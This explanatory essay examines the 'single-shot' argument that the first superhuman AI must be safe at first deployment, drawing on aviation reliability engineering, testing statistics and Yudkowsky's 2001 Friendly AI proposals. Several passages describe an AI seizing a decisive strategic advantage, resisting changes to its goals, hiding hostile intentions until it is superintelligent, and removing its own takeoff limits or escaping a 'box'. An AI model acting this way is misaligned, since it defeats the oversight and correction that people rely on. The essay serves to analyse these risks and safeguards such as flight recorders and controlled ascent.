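# Fast AI takeoff, the single-shot assumption and the case against iterative safety engineering

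## What is the single-shot argument, and what would it rule out?

The single-shot argument in AI safety starts from the assumption that the first AI far more capable than people must be safe when first built, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. If so, engineers cannot make it safe the way they do most machines, by testing them, watching them fail and repairing them. The argument goes back to texts from 2001 and 2008, and AI researchers still dispute it.

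Aviation is a good example of the ordinary method, because the Boeing 737 MAX was made safer after fatal crashes. Two of the airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 737 Max cleared by FAA to take to the skies again*. Regulators grounded the type in March 2019. Investigators found fault with MCAS, an automatic anti-stall system that relied on a single sensor, according to DW's *Boeing 737 Max cleared to fly again by FAA*. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020 and issued a directive that made repairs compulsory. FlightGlobal reported that MCAS now takes input from both of the jet's angle-of-attack sensors.

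If the first AI far beyond human ability had aims its makers never intended and the power to pursue them, then on the single-shot view there would be no inquiry and no second version, because the failure would kill the investigators too. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts this with test pilots. When a pilot dies in a badly designed aircraft, colleagues can carry on the work, whereas a failed superintelligence would kill everyone.

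### The terms

Alignment means giving an AI aims and dispositions that its makers and others can safely live with. It concerns what a system would do with its abilities, however limited they are, so a weak system can be badly misaligned and still do little damage.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts hours to weeks, too short for people to study a failure and respond. A slow (or soft) takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems change the world before much stronger ones exist. Even a slow takeoff, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pictures it, would be like an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, according to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. Some writers use the terms differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reserved "slow" for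 decades or centuries and called a takeoff of months or years "moderate", according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*.

Speed is also different from smoothness. CeSIA points out that progress can be very rapid and still follow a predictable curve, or be slow on average with sudden jumps.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement: an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, so that gains feed further gains. Bostrom's model of this, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises, is a simple ratio:

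$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the "optimization power", or the effort put into improving it, and $R$ is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. While people do the work, $O$ depends on budgets and staff. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so $O$ rises as $I$ rises. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If $R$ falls at the same time, the intervals shrink, perhaps from a month to a week to a day. If $R$ rises steeply enough, growth slows even though the system is still improving itself. Predicting the speed of takeoff from recursive self-improvement therefore requires an assumption about $R$. Yudkowsky uses the word FOOM for the case in which the process runs away inside a single project, and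 the discussion site LessWrong uses it in describing his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power over everyone else to take control if the holder tries. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which restates Bostrom's book as a list of premises, defines it by what any power on Earth could do to stop the holder. The holder need not use the advantage, but once an AI has it, people can no longer rely on limits to what the AI can do and depend entirely on what it chooses to do.

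Iterative safety engineering means making a technology safer through repeated testing, incident analysis, repair and gradual release. The 737 MAX went through one round of this cycle. AI companies go through smaller rounds when they find wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions (a "jailbreak") and fix the weakness in the next version.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument fits into four premises.

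1. AI will go from harmless to overwhelming faster than people can respond.
2. The first system to get there fixes the outcome.
3. Failures of weaker systems teach too little about that system.
4. Safety engineering works only by learning from failures.

The conclusion is that the safety of the first overwhelming system must come from theory that people complete beforehand.

The first three premises together rule out learning from failure in time to make the dangerous system safe. Lessons from its weaker predecessors are insufficient (premise 3), engineers have no time to learn while it is gaining power (premise 1), and once it has failed, the outcome is already fixed (premise 2). Premise 4 is that engineers have no other way of making things safe. If any one of the four premises is false, ordinary engineering might still work.

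Premise 1 compares how fast an AI improves with how fast people can investigate and correct failures. The 737 MAX gives a rough idea of the second speed. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and the review then took 20 months. A three-week takeoff would end before a similar inquiry had properly begun. A five-year takeoff might allow time for one or two, provided that somebody recognised the significance of the first failure.

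The second premise rests partly on the idea that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage and bad aims could prevent any later attempt to do better. Bostrom also argued, according to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of his 2014 book, that an AI will resist attempts to change its final goals once it is running, so its makers get one chance to give it the right ones. The reasoning is that almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. Even an ordinary request could lead to disaster, as in an example from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The premise also has a hopeful version, in which a well-aligned first system secures a good future. *Preparing for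 the Intelligence Explosion* says that many people who expect superintelligence think outcomes are all-or-nothing and depend on alignment.

Premise 3 needs the most explaining, since people do learn things from weak systems. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a reason to doubt that they learn enough. Before a certain point, an AI cannot kill its makers and, if it reasons correctly, can see that it cannot. After that point, it can kill them and can see that it can. All the testing happens before that point, but the results have to hold after it. The companion page compares this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, should be dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his behaviour there is a poor guide to what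 he would do in command of an army.

Researchers could try to test a weaker AI by fooling it into believing that it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their companion page that an AI that falls for the trick is, for that reason, less capable than the one that matters. To apply the result to that more capable AI, researchers would need a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and they could not have tested that theory in the conditions where they most need it.

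The fourth premise, unlike the others, is about engineers, and the argument depends on its word "only." If engineers can also make a system safe before its first use, by means that do not depend on earlier failures of the same kind, then premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion would still not follow. A writer can accept much of the argument without accepting this premise. Bostrom rejected trial and error for existential risks, those that threaten extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and wrote that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Yet the same 2002 paper lists ordinary design choices that engineers could make before any failure to keep self-replicating nanomachines from accidentally spreading out of control, such as making them depend on a rare chemical that does not occur in nature.

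The four premises and the conclusion are best read as a composite that should not be attributed in full to any one author. Yudkowsky rejects the bluntest form of the conclusion in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), where he denies ever having held that people should get everything right from pure theory.

### What the conclusion rules out and what it leaves

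Under the single-shot argument, testing to failure and incident reporting could no longer be the main route to safety. Engineers test a structure to failure by loading it until it breaks, which shows them its limits. The equivalent for an overwhelming AI would be to give it a real opportunity to take over and see what it did, but under premise 2 nobody could learn from a bad result. An incident report is useful only if people survive, have time to write it and can apply its recommendations to a next version.

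Staged release is the third, and perhaps the most relevant to how companies work now. A developer gives a system to a few users, watches for trouble and widens access as confidence grows, so each stage tests whether the next is safe. If premise 3 holds, that test fails at the stage where the system first becomes able to take control, because it behaved well at earlier stages when it didn't have that option. CeSIA illustrates the point about time with jailbreaks, saying that companies can patch them one by one today but might have to solve them all before deployment in a fast takeoff.

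If the single-shot argument is right, testing can still remove lesser faults, and experiments on weak systems can still supply material for a theory. But a good record with weak systems isn't enough to justify switching on the decisive one.

The single-shot argument would not rule out all safety work. People can still work out on paper how a system might go wrong, and Bostrom called for this kind of foresight, together with a willingness to pay for preventive action. They can also use mathematical proof, but a proof applies only to a description of a machine, and someone must still judge whether the description fits. Yudkowsky goes further in *Irretrievability* and says mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. Developers can also be cautious. For instance, they can confine an AI to a "box" without direct access to the outside world, one of the control methods that Reason describes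 from Bostrom's book, although the box would have to work the first time.

The remaining option is not to build the system, or to delay building it. Bostrom told Noema, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to develop it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more starkly on their companion page that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have a strong predictive theory, but AI has no such theory, so the world should back off. The same premises that make theory necessary therefore support delay whenever the theory is missing.

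### Three claims that people run together

Much of the dispute over the argument comes from treating three claims as one: that takeoff is fast, that there is one decisive try, and that experiments teach nothing. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often moves from the second claim to the third. In the post itself, Yudkowsky complains that critics treat "one try" as though it meant FOOM, or meant that nobody can learn from earlier AIs. In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he insisted on getting alignment right on the "first critical try" but granted that less powerful systems can yield all sorts of information.

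Another reader in the same comments uses the example of an asteroid to distinguish a time limit from a critical try, and the example can be extended to all three claims.

Suppose an asteroid will strike in two months and engineers can launch a rocket at it every week. Time is very short, but they have several tries. A miss loses only one rocket, and the tracking data help them aim the next.

If the asteroid were instead a century away and the only defence were a shield close to the Earth, the builders would be in no hurry and could learn a great deal by firing small rocks at sample panels. But only the asteroid's arrival would test the whole shield, and if the shield failed, nobody would build another. So there can be only one decisive try even when there is plenty of time and experiments are informative.

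For the third claim, imagine small asteroids that arrive every few decades and do only local damage. We would have plenty of time and many attempts at deflecting them, but each asteroid would be made of such different material that we would learn nothing from one about how to deflect the next.

Yudkowsky drew part of this distinction in *AGI Ruin*. He argues there that a deadline would threaten humanity even with unlimited safe retries, and that having only one try would threaten it even with unlimited time.

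The first two claims correspond to premises 1 and 2. The third, that we learn nothing from experiments, is stronger than premise 3, which requires only that we learn too little from weaker systems. One defender of Yudkowsky in the comments compares the difference to paying rent by selling paintings, where everyone agrees that sales bring in money and the open question is whether they bring in enough by the end of the month. A single useful lesson from a weak AI refutes the third claim, but refuting premise 3 requires showing that the lessons add up to enough.

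## How do engineers learn from failure, and what does that learning require?

Whether engineers can learn enough from weaker AI systems depends partly on how they turn a failure into a better design. Reliability engineering, the discipline that measures and reduces how often a product fails, has a routine for this, known in US defence procurement as "test, analyze, and fix". The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) sets out its steps.

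### The loop from test to incident report

Engineers run the whole system and record every failure. They trace each failure to its root cause, which may be in a part, the software, the manufacturing process, the maintenance or the way people operate the machine. Then they change the design and run the test again. The retest has to show that the failure is gone and that the repair hasn't introduced a new one.

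Early rounds of testing usually bring the largest gains because the most frequent failures show up first. A fault that occurs every ten hours will appear in the first days, while one that occurs every ten years will probably reach the customer.

No test programme can match years of ordinary use, so the next step is a limited release. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with airliners. A successful type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but test flights before certification might number only about 1,000. That is far too few to support a safety claim about the whole lifetime, but together with other evidence about the design, it may be enough to support one about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the record supports a claim about the next six months and a larger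 fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a mathematical version of this reasoning that Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles.

Once the product is in wider use, operators record its hours of use and the failures that occur. These field data can correct the earlier tests. The National Research Council warns that laboratory tests early in development can suggest a considerably longer time between failures than a later field test does. Incident reports describe what happened in a particular case and under what conditions, which the totals leave out. Engineers use both to look for causes, and the loop starts again.

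### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet 1, the first pressurised passenger jet, is a good example of the loop of learning from failure, because it failed twice before it succeeded. The facts below come from the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the Comet entered service, a Comet airliner broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian inquiry attributed the crash to the storm or to the pilot's handling of it. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland made modifications to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", including engine fire, flutter of the control surfaces and fatigue of the wing. (Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part.) Nobody yet suspected fatigue of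 the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March with the cause still unknown, and sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

This time the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The Naples wreckage lay about 3,300 feet down, so investigators concentrated on the wreckage off Elba, where they used underwater television cameras and had raised 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. Meanwhile engineers submerged a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water because it compresses far less than air, so a rupture would be mild enough for them to repair the fuselage and continue the test. A rupture under air pressure would have destroyed the fuselage, as happened in the accidents.

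The fuselage had made 1,230 real flights and another 1,830 simulated ones when it split at the corner of a squarish hatch window. Investigators used the result to work out where the matching piece of the Elba aircraft should have fallen, and searchers found it within hours. The piece came from the cabin roof, held two more squarish windows and showed clear signs of fatigue.

De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue. Its test fuselage had survived 16,000 pressure cycles, well above the planned life of 10,000, yet the Elba aircraft had failed after 1,290 flights and the Naples one after 900. De Havilland had earlier used the same fuselage for a strength test at up to twice the working pressure. The overload had altered the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had received that treatment, so the strength test, which was more severe than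 the rules required, had made the fuselage a worse guide to the fleet.

The inquiry led to changes at de Havilland and other manufacturers. De Havilland used oval windows from the Comet 1XB onwards, and UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* notes that aircraft windows today are round or oval. On 1 July 1956, a revision of the British airworthiness requirements made manufacturers fatigue-test a complete pressure cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. The Comet returned to passenger service as the Comet 4, four years after the Naples crash.

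### How quickly does reliability grow?

In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed a regularity in this kind of improvement. He divided the total test time by the number of failures so far, which gives an average time between failures, and plotted it against the test time on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line. Engineers in many industries have since seen the same pattern, according to NIST's *Duane plots*, a page from the handbook of the US standards institute. A straight line on such a plot means a power law, and the usual statistical version of it, the Crow-AMSAA model, is

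$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}$$

where $N(t)$ is the expected number of failures by total test time $t$, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\beta$ describes the trend. If $\beta = 1$, failures keep coming at the same rate and the fixes are achieving nothing. If $\beta$ is below 1 the fixes are working, and above 1 the system is getting worse. The failure rate at time $t$, as JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) gives it, is $\lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$. The mean time between failures is the inverse of that rate:

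$$\text{MTBF}(t) = \frac{t^{\,1-\beta}}{\lambda\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.6$, so that the mean time between failures grows as $t^{0.4}$. Ten times as much testing then multiplies it by about 2.5, and a tenfold increase takes $10^{2.5}$, or roughly 316, times as much testing. According to NIST, the exponent $1-\beta$ falls between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all improvement programmes, and 0.6 is close to the best anyone achieves. Even with an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold improvement takes about 46 times as much testing, and with 0.3 it takes more than 2,000 times as much.

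In one of NIST's worked examples, a 1,500-hour test produced eight failures, the first three within 145 hours and the last two at 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The fitted exponent is 0.437, and the estimated time between failures at the end of the test is 333 hours. Estimates from so few failures are imprecise. In a similar example with ten failures, NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives an estimate of 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours.

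Debugging software also brings diminishing returns. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) analyses the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Littlewood gives two reasons. As a program improves, its remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In a set of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years.

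Engineers also can't safely assume that the curve continues. NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* reports that, in failure data Crow used to illustrate the model, the cumulative failure rate drops steeply over the first few failures and then levels off. Littlewood also points out that the latest repair may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed, and that the earlier history can't rule this out. For safety-critical software, he recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running time since the last change.

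Duane's line also presupposes a supply of failures. A system whose first failure is final would never provide a second point to plot.

### What a run of successes can show

If engineers count only failure-free trials, the arithmetic is simple. Let $p$ be the chance that the system fails in any one trial. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, they need enough trials that a system at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

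$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, a figure that also appears in the documentation of reliability, a Python package. For a small limit $p$, the required number of trials is about $3/p$. Drug safety specialists use this formula in reverse as the "rule of three". If none of $n$ patients suffers a given side effect, the upper 95% limit on its frequency is about $3/n$, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

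| Trials passed without a failure | Failure probability is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Higher confidence requires more trials. Littlewood puts the number for 99% confidence in the same 1-in-1,000 limit at about 4,600, and for 1 in 10,000 at 46,000. Engineers ran a test on that scale for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. For rare accidents, the number of trials needed soon exceeds what a developer can run before release. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, and RAND calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

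The top row of the table covers a system that gets one trial. If it succeeds, the result rules out only a failure probability of 95% or more. The system may still have been reliable, but one success is very little evidence of that, since a system that fails nine times in ten would still pass one trial in ten. The people who must decide whether to switch it on have no trials of it at all, and with $n = 0$ the formula excludes nothing. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster was below 1%, they would need 299 trials without a failure, all of something that resembled the real event closely enough to count. For an AI that might be able to seize control, any confidence must come from tests of other systems, tests of the same system in safer conditions, or an understanding of how it works.

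Developers can use copies and simulations to put a program through millions of trials in a day, but this may not solve the problem. The formula assumes independent trials, and a million variations on one situation may amount to little more than one trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines the case where an assessor allows for the possibility that test results are positively correlated. Cautious confidence in the system first rises with each success, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero, roughly because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another.

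### Why testing could never certify an airliner's software

Civil aviation requires more reliability from its critical software than any of these tests could show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a typical requirement for systems whose failure can kill, a failure probability of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testing a single unit would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years, and one failure is still weak evidence. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would need three failures and 342 years of testing on the 10,000 units to distinguish such a system from one ten times worse, with small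 chances of error in either direction.

They then asked whether repeated testing and fixing would take less time, since reliability growth models let engineers use the whole debugging history. They fitted one to data from six programs and extrapolated. For the first program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Faster testing helps with slow systems, but even if a system received only one input a minute and engineers could test it at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years. Somebody would also have to check that each output was correct.

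Engineers also hoped to make software reliable through redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the versions vote, the system fails only when at least two of them are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, that would happen about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. Butler and Finelli describe a system whose versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. Engineers could test it for a century and would probably see no joint failure.

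They concluded that the industry was in a "terrible bind", and had to either accept a less demanding requirement or give up on demonstrating the original one by experiment. Two decades later Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that there were still limits on what anyone can credibly claim about a system before it goes into operation. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but as the number of tests stopped being the obstacle, doubts about the test set-up became more important, such as whether it recognises a wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier work, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

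None of this shows that the software was unsafe. Littlewood distinguishes a system's actual reliability from the reliability that anyone can demonstrate before it is used, and he notes that the service records of recent airliners had borne out their makers' advance claims. But competent engineers also made such judgements about the Ariane 5 rocket and were wrong. Strigini (2025) remarks in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses used to authorise operation "are so often wrong".

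Engineers have never relied on trial statistics alone to judge safety. They also relied on sound development practice, on analysis and proof, and on system safety, the discipline of designing hazards out before use. Aviation has long put software into service on evidence that no run of trials could supply, which weakens the single-shot argument's fourth premise, that safety engineering works only by learning from failures. But the aviation example is less reassuring than it may seem, because engineers could still learn when those judgements were wrong. When an airliner crashes because its makers misjudged its safety, other people investigate and the regulator can ground the remaining aircraft.

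### Five conditions for learning

Each step of the loop can break down, and most of these breakdowns occurred in the Comet's history. A failure makes the next system safer only if five conditions are met.

1. The failure is survivable. The three Comet crashes killed 99 people, but the manufacturer, the investigators and the rest of the industry remained to use what they learned. Engineers can sometimes arrange for this condition to hold, as they did by filling the test cabin with water.
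2. Somebody notices it. A crash is hard to miss, but the cracks that preceded it grew unobserved through hundreds of normal flights. With software, a wrong output can pass for a right one.
3. Investigators can find its cause. After Elba, de Havilland repaired everything it could think of except the part that had failed, and the aircraft went back into service with the fault intact.
4. The next system resembles the one that failed. Otherwise the repair, or the reassurance, may not carry over, as with the fuselage that lasted 16,000 cycles.
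5. There is time to fix the fault before it does its damage again. Sixteen days of renewed flying were enough for a third crash.

Resemblance is a matter of degree, and it can be low even for the same machine when its operating conditions change. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures and then test at high ones. Its reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults than before. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much evidence carries over when an autonomous vehicle moves to a new operating area. In its worked example, the new area is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios compared with 14% in the old, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area can replace only about 120 in the new. The exact ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but it shows that evidence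 can lose most of its weight in a new setting and still count for something.

Engineers can meet the time condition by working faster, though a software patch may take hours while a new fuselage takes years. They can also delay the next exposure, for example by grounding an aircraft. The Comet inquiry could take months because no Comets were carrying passengers in the meantime.

A fast takeoff removes the time to fix a failure. It also makes the cause harder to find, because investigation takes time, and de Havilland's modifications to the Comet after the Elba crash show the danger of hurried repairs. Successive versions of the AI will probably also resemble each other less. If an AI's abilities multiply within two weeks, the last version anyone examined may be a poor guide to the one now running, though how poor depends on what has changed besides its speed and skill.

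Speed alone does not decide the other two conditions, which are that people notice a failure and that they survive it. Whether they notice depends on how well they can observe the system and on whether it conceals what it is doing, which could stop them from noticing whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years. Whether they survive depends on how much power the system can gain. A fast takeoff makes it easier for one system to get far ahead of everyone else, but an unsurvivable failure could also follow a gradual rise. A slow takeoff would therefore give engineers time to investigate and repair failures, but it would not guarantee that they survive the failure they most need to learn from.

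## Where did the idea of a decisive first design come from, and what research followed from it?

The idea that one machine's design could settle humanity's future is older than any claim that this would happen within weeks. The statistician I. J. Good put forward an early version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving people.

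Good's better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often omit this condition and the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early.

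Good's condition that the machine be docile makes the first machine decisive, because he expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it. If it weren't docile, they would have to work this out without its help while it went on designing its successors. But the passage gives no speed for the intelligence explosion and no method for making the machine docile. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), the novelist Vernor Vinge drew heavily on the passage in a 1993 essay that raised the possibility of human extinction.

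### A safety margin that was also a forecast

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study, Yudkowsky (2001) described a fast takeoff and called for getting the first version right. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

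Section 2.2 of the study argues that a "conservative" assumption means one thing to a forecaster and nearly the opposite to an engineer. Someone estimating the income from a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic. The engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky then sets out two columns of assumptions about AI, including these:

| Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer of Friendly AI |
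|---|---|
| AI improves itself slowly and needs human help | AI changes its own design rapidly, without human input |
| Slow takeoff, over months or years | Hard takeoff, in weeks or hours |
| AI has to cooperate with people to survive | AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and far more power than people |
| Someone can pull the plug on the first version | "Get it right the first time", with zero nonrecoverable errors |

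The word "nonrecoverable" in the last row is important because it means the first version may contain many mistakes, as long as none of them destroys the ability to correct the others. Under a second list, designers should assume faulty hardware, an AI that could probably hide hostile thoughts, and programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors. Yudkowsky calls programmer error "nearly certain" and wants an AI that can recover from it.

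Yudkowsky also argued for preparing for the extreme case even if it is unlikely. An AI that controls a city's traffic endangers a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. Yudkowsky did not hold strictly to this arithmetic, but he thought designers should consider stakes as well as probabilities when choosing which scenarios to prepare for. He also warned that they can choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve.

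So far this is a safety margin, but in section 2.3 Yudkowsky says that he pictures an ultrarapid takeoff because he thinks it "actually the most likely scenario", as well as the conservative one. He probably did not derive this forecast from the safety margin. In a 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, he already expected self-improving AI to advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", based on his own design for such a system.

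A worst case and a forecast support different conclusions. Suppose a shutdown mechanism takes 1 unit of effort to build and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units in a fast takeoff. It is worth building if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 0.1%, and if takeoff is slow, its builders waste only 1 unit. Now suppose a research group gives up experiments on weak systems to work on theory. The group gains 100 units if takeoff is fast but loses 50 if it is slow, because it misses what the experiments would have taught it. The switch is worthwhile only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in three. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small probability can justify adding a safeguard and cannot justify replacing one research method with another without much stronger assumptions about the stakes.

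The single-shot argument depends on its first premise, the forecast that AI *will* outrun people's ability to respond. If AI only *might* do so, developers should build in protection against a fast takeoff and also keep learning from experiments.

### The engineering in *Creating Friendly AI*

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed both. Much of his study describes safeguards that a safety engineer would recognise, starting with layered mistake detection. The AI checks a plan for errors while inventing it and again when the plan is complete. It also checks whether the action could have large, irreversible effects and, if so, must look further ahead for harmful consequences. For example, it should look further ahead before dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window than before opening a bottle of Coke.

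Yudkowsky also treated small failures as evidence about large ones. He expected programmers to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI act in an unfriendly way, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures of its goals before one that went unnoticed. If none of the innocent mistakes had caused such a failure, the programmers could be fairly confident that they hadn't missed one. This reasoning relies on learning from weaker systems, which will teach too little according to premise 3. He added that the inference could fail if an early error corrupted the AI's goals before it was clever enough to find the fault but after it was clever enough to hide it.

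Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" to expose an AI that concealed its intentions. An AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably realise that it was at odds with its programmers and pretend to be friendly until it became superintelligent. He wanted to run the AI on fully deterministic hardware and record every input with its exact timing, so that investigators could later reconstruct its state at any moment. They would have unlimited time to look for the moment when it decided to hide its intentions, and to stay hidden, the AI would have to evade detection by every tool that anyone might later invent. The recorder had to run from the first version onwards, and he thought that only very well-funded projects could afford it. As a cheaper substitute, the AI could help build a subsystem that wrote readable summaries of its thoughts to a record that nobody could alter.

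Yudkowsky proposed "controlled ascent" to limit the speed of a takeoff. He imagined a self-improving program that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. If it made 50,000 within 24 hours, it would stop improving itself and call the programmers. At 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. The program would check the count after every improvement, because a lot could happen in an hour. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard. A count would miss a takeoff that consists of a few very good improvements, and an AI that understood its own code might remove the limit unless it accepted the reasons for it. Still, he treated the length of a takeoff as something designers can influence.

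He criticised an earlier project, Eurisko, for having no such protection. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved its own rules of thumb, and its only safeguard was that a hard takeoff was impossible for it. Manhattan Project physicists, by contrast, had at least calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

At this stage Yudkowsky had little faith in proof. He cited his own "Law of Pragmatism", that any kind of thinking with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. The institute planned to write an AI with him as lead researcher.

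### From writing code to waiting for a theory

Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, according to his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He concluded that his 1997 AI proposals would have led to disaster, to the extent that they were coherent at all. He had previously argued that it was reasonable to go ahead without complete knowledge and accept the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now decided that he should not proceed until he knew positively that it was safe, and that he was not ready to write code.

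Yudkowsky says little in the essay about the speed of takeoff. His main reasons are that friendly designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, that he did not know how to produce one, and that a failed attempt could kill everyone. He already expected a hard takeoff when he planned to write code, so that expectation alone can't explain why he stopped.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would probably take so long that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. Another commenter replied that building AI sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The commenter agreed that work on AI designs could yield insights, but thought it dangerous and wanted it kept strictly subordinate to the safety problem.

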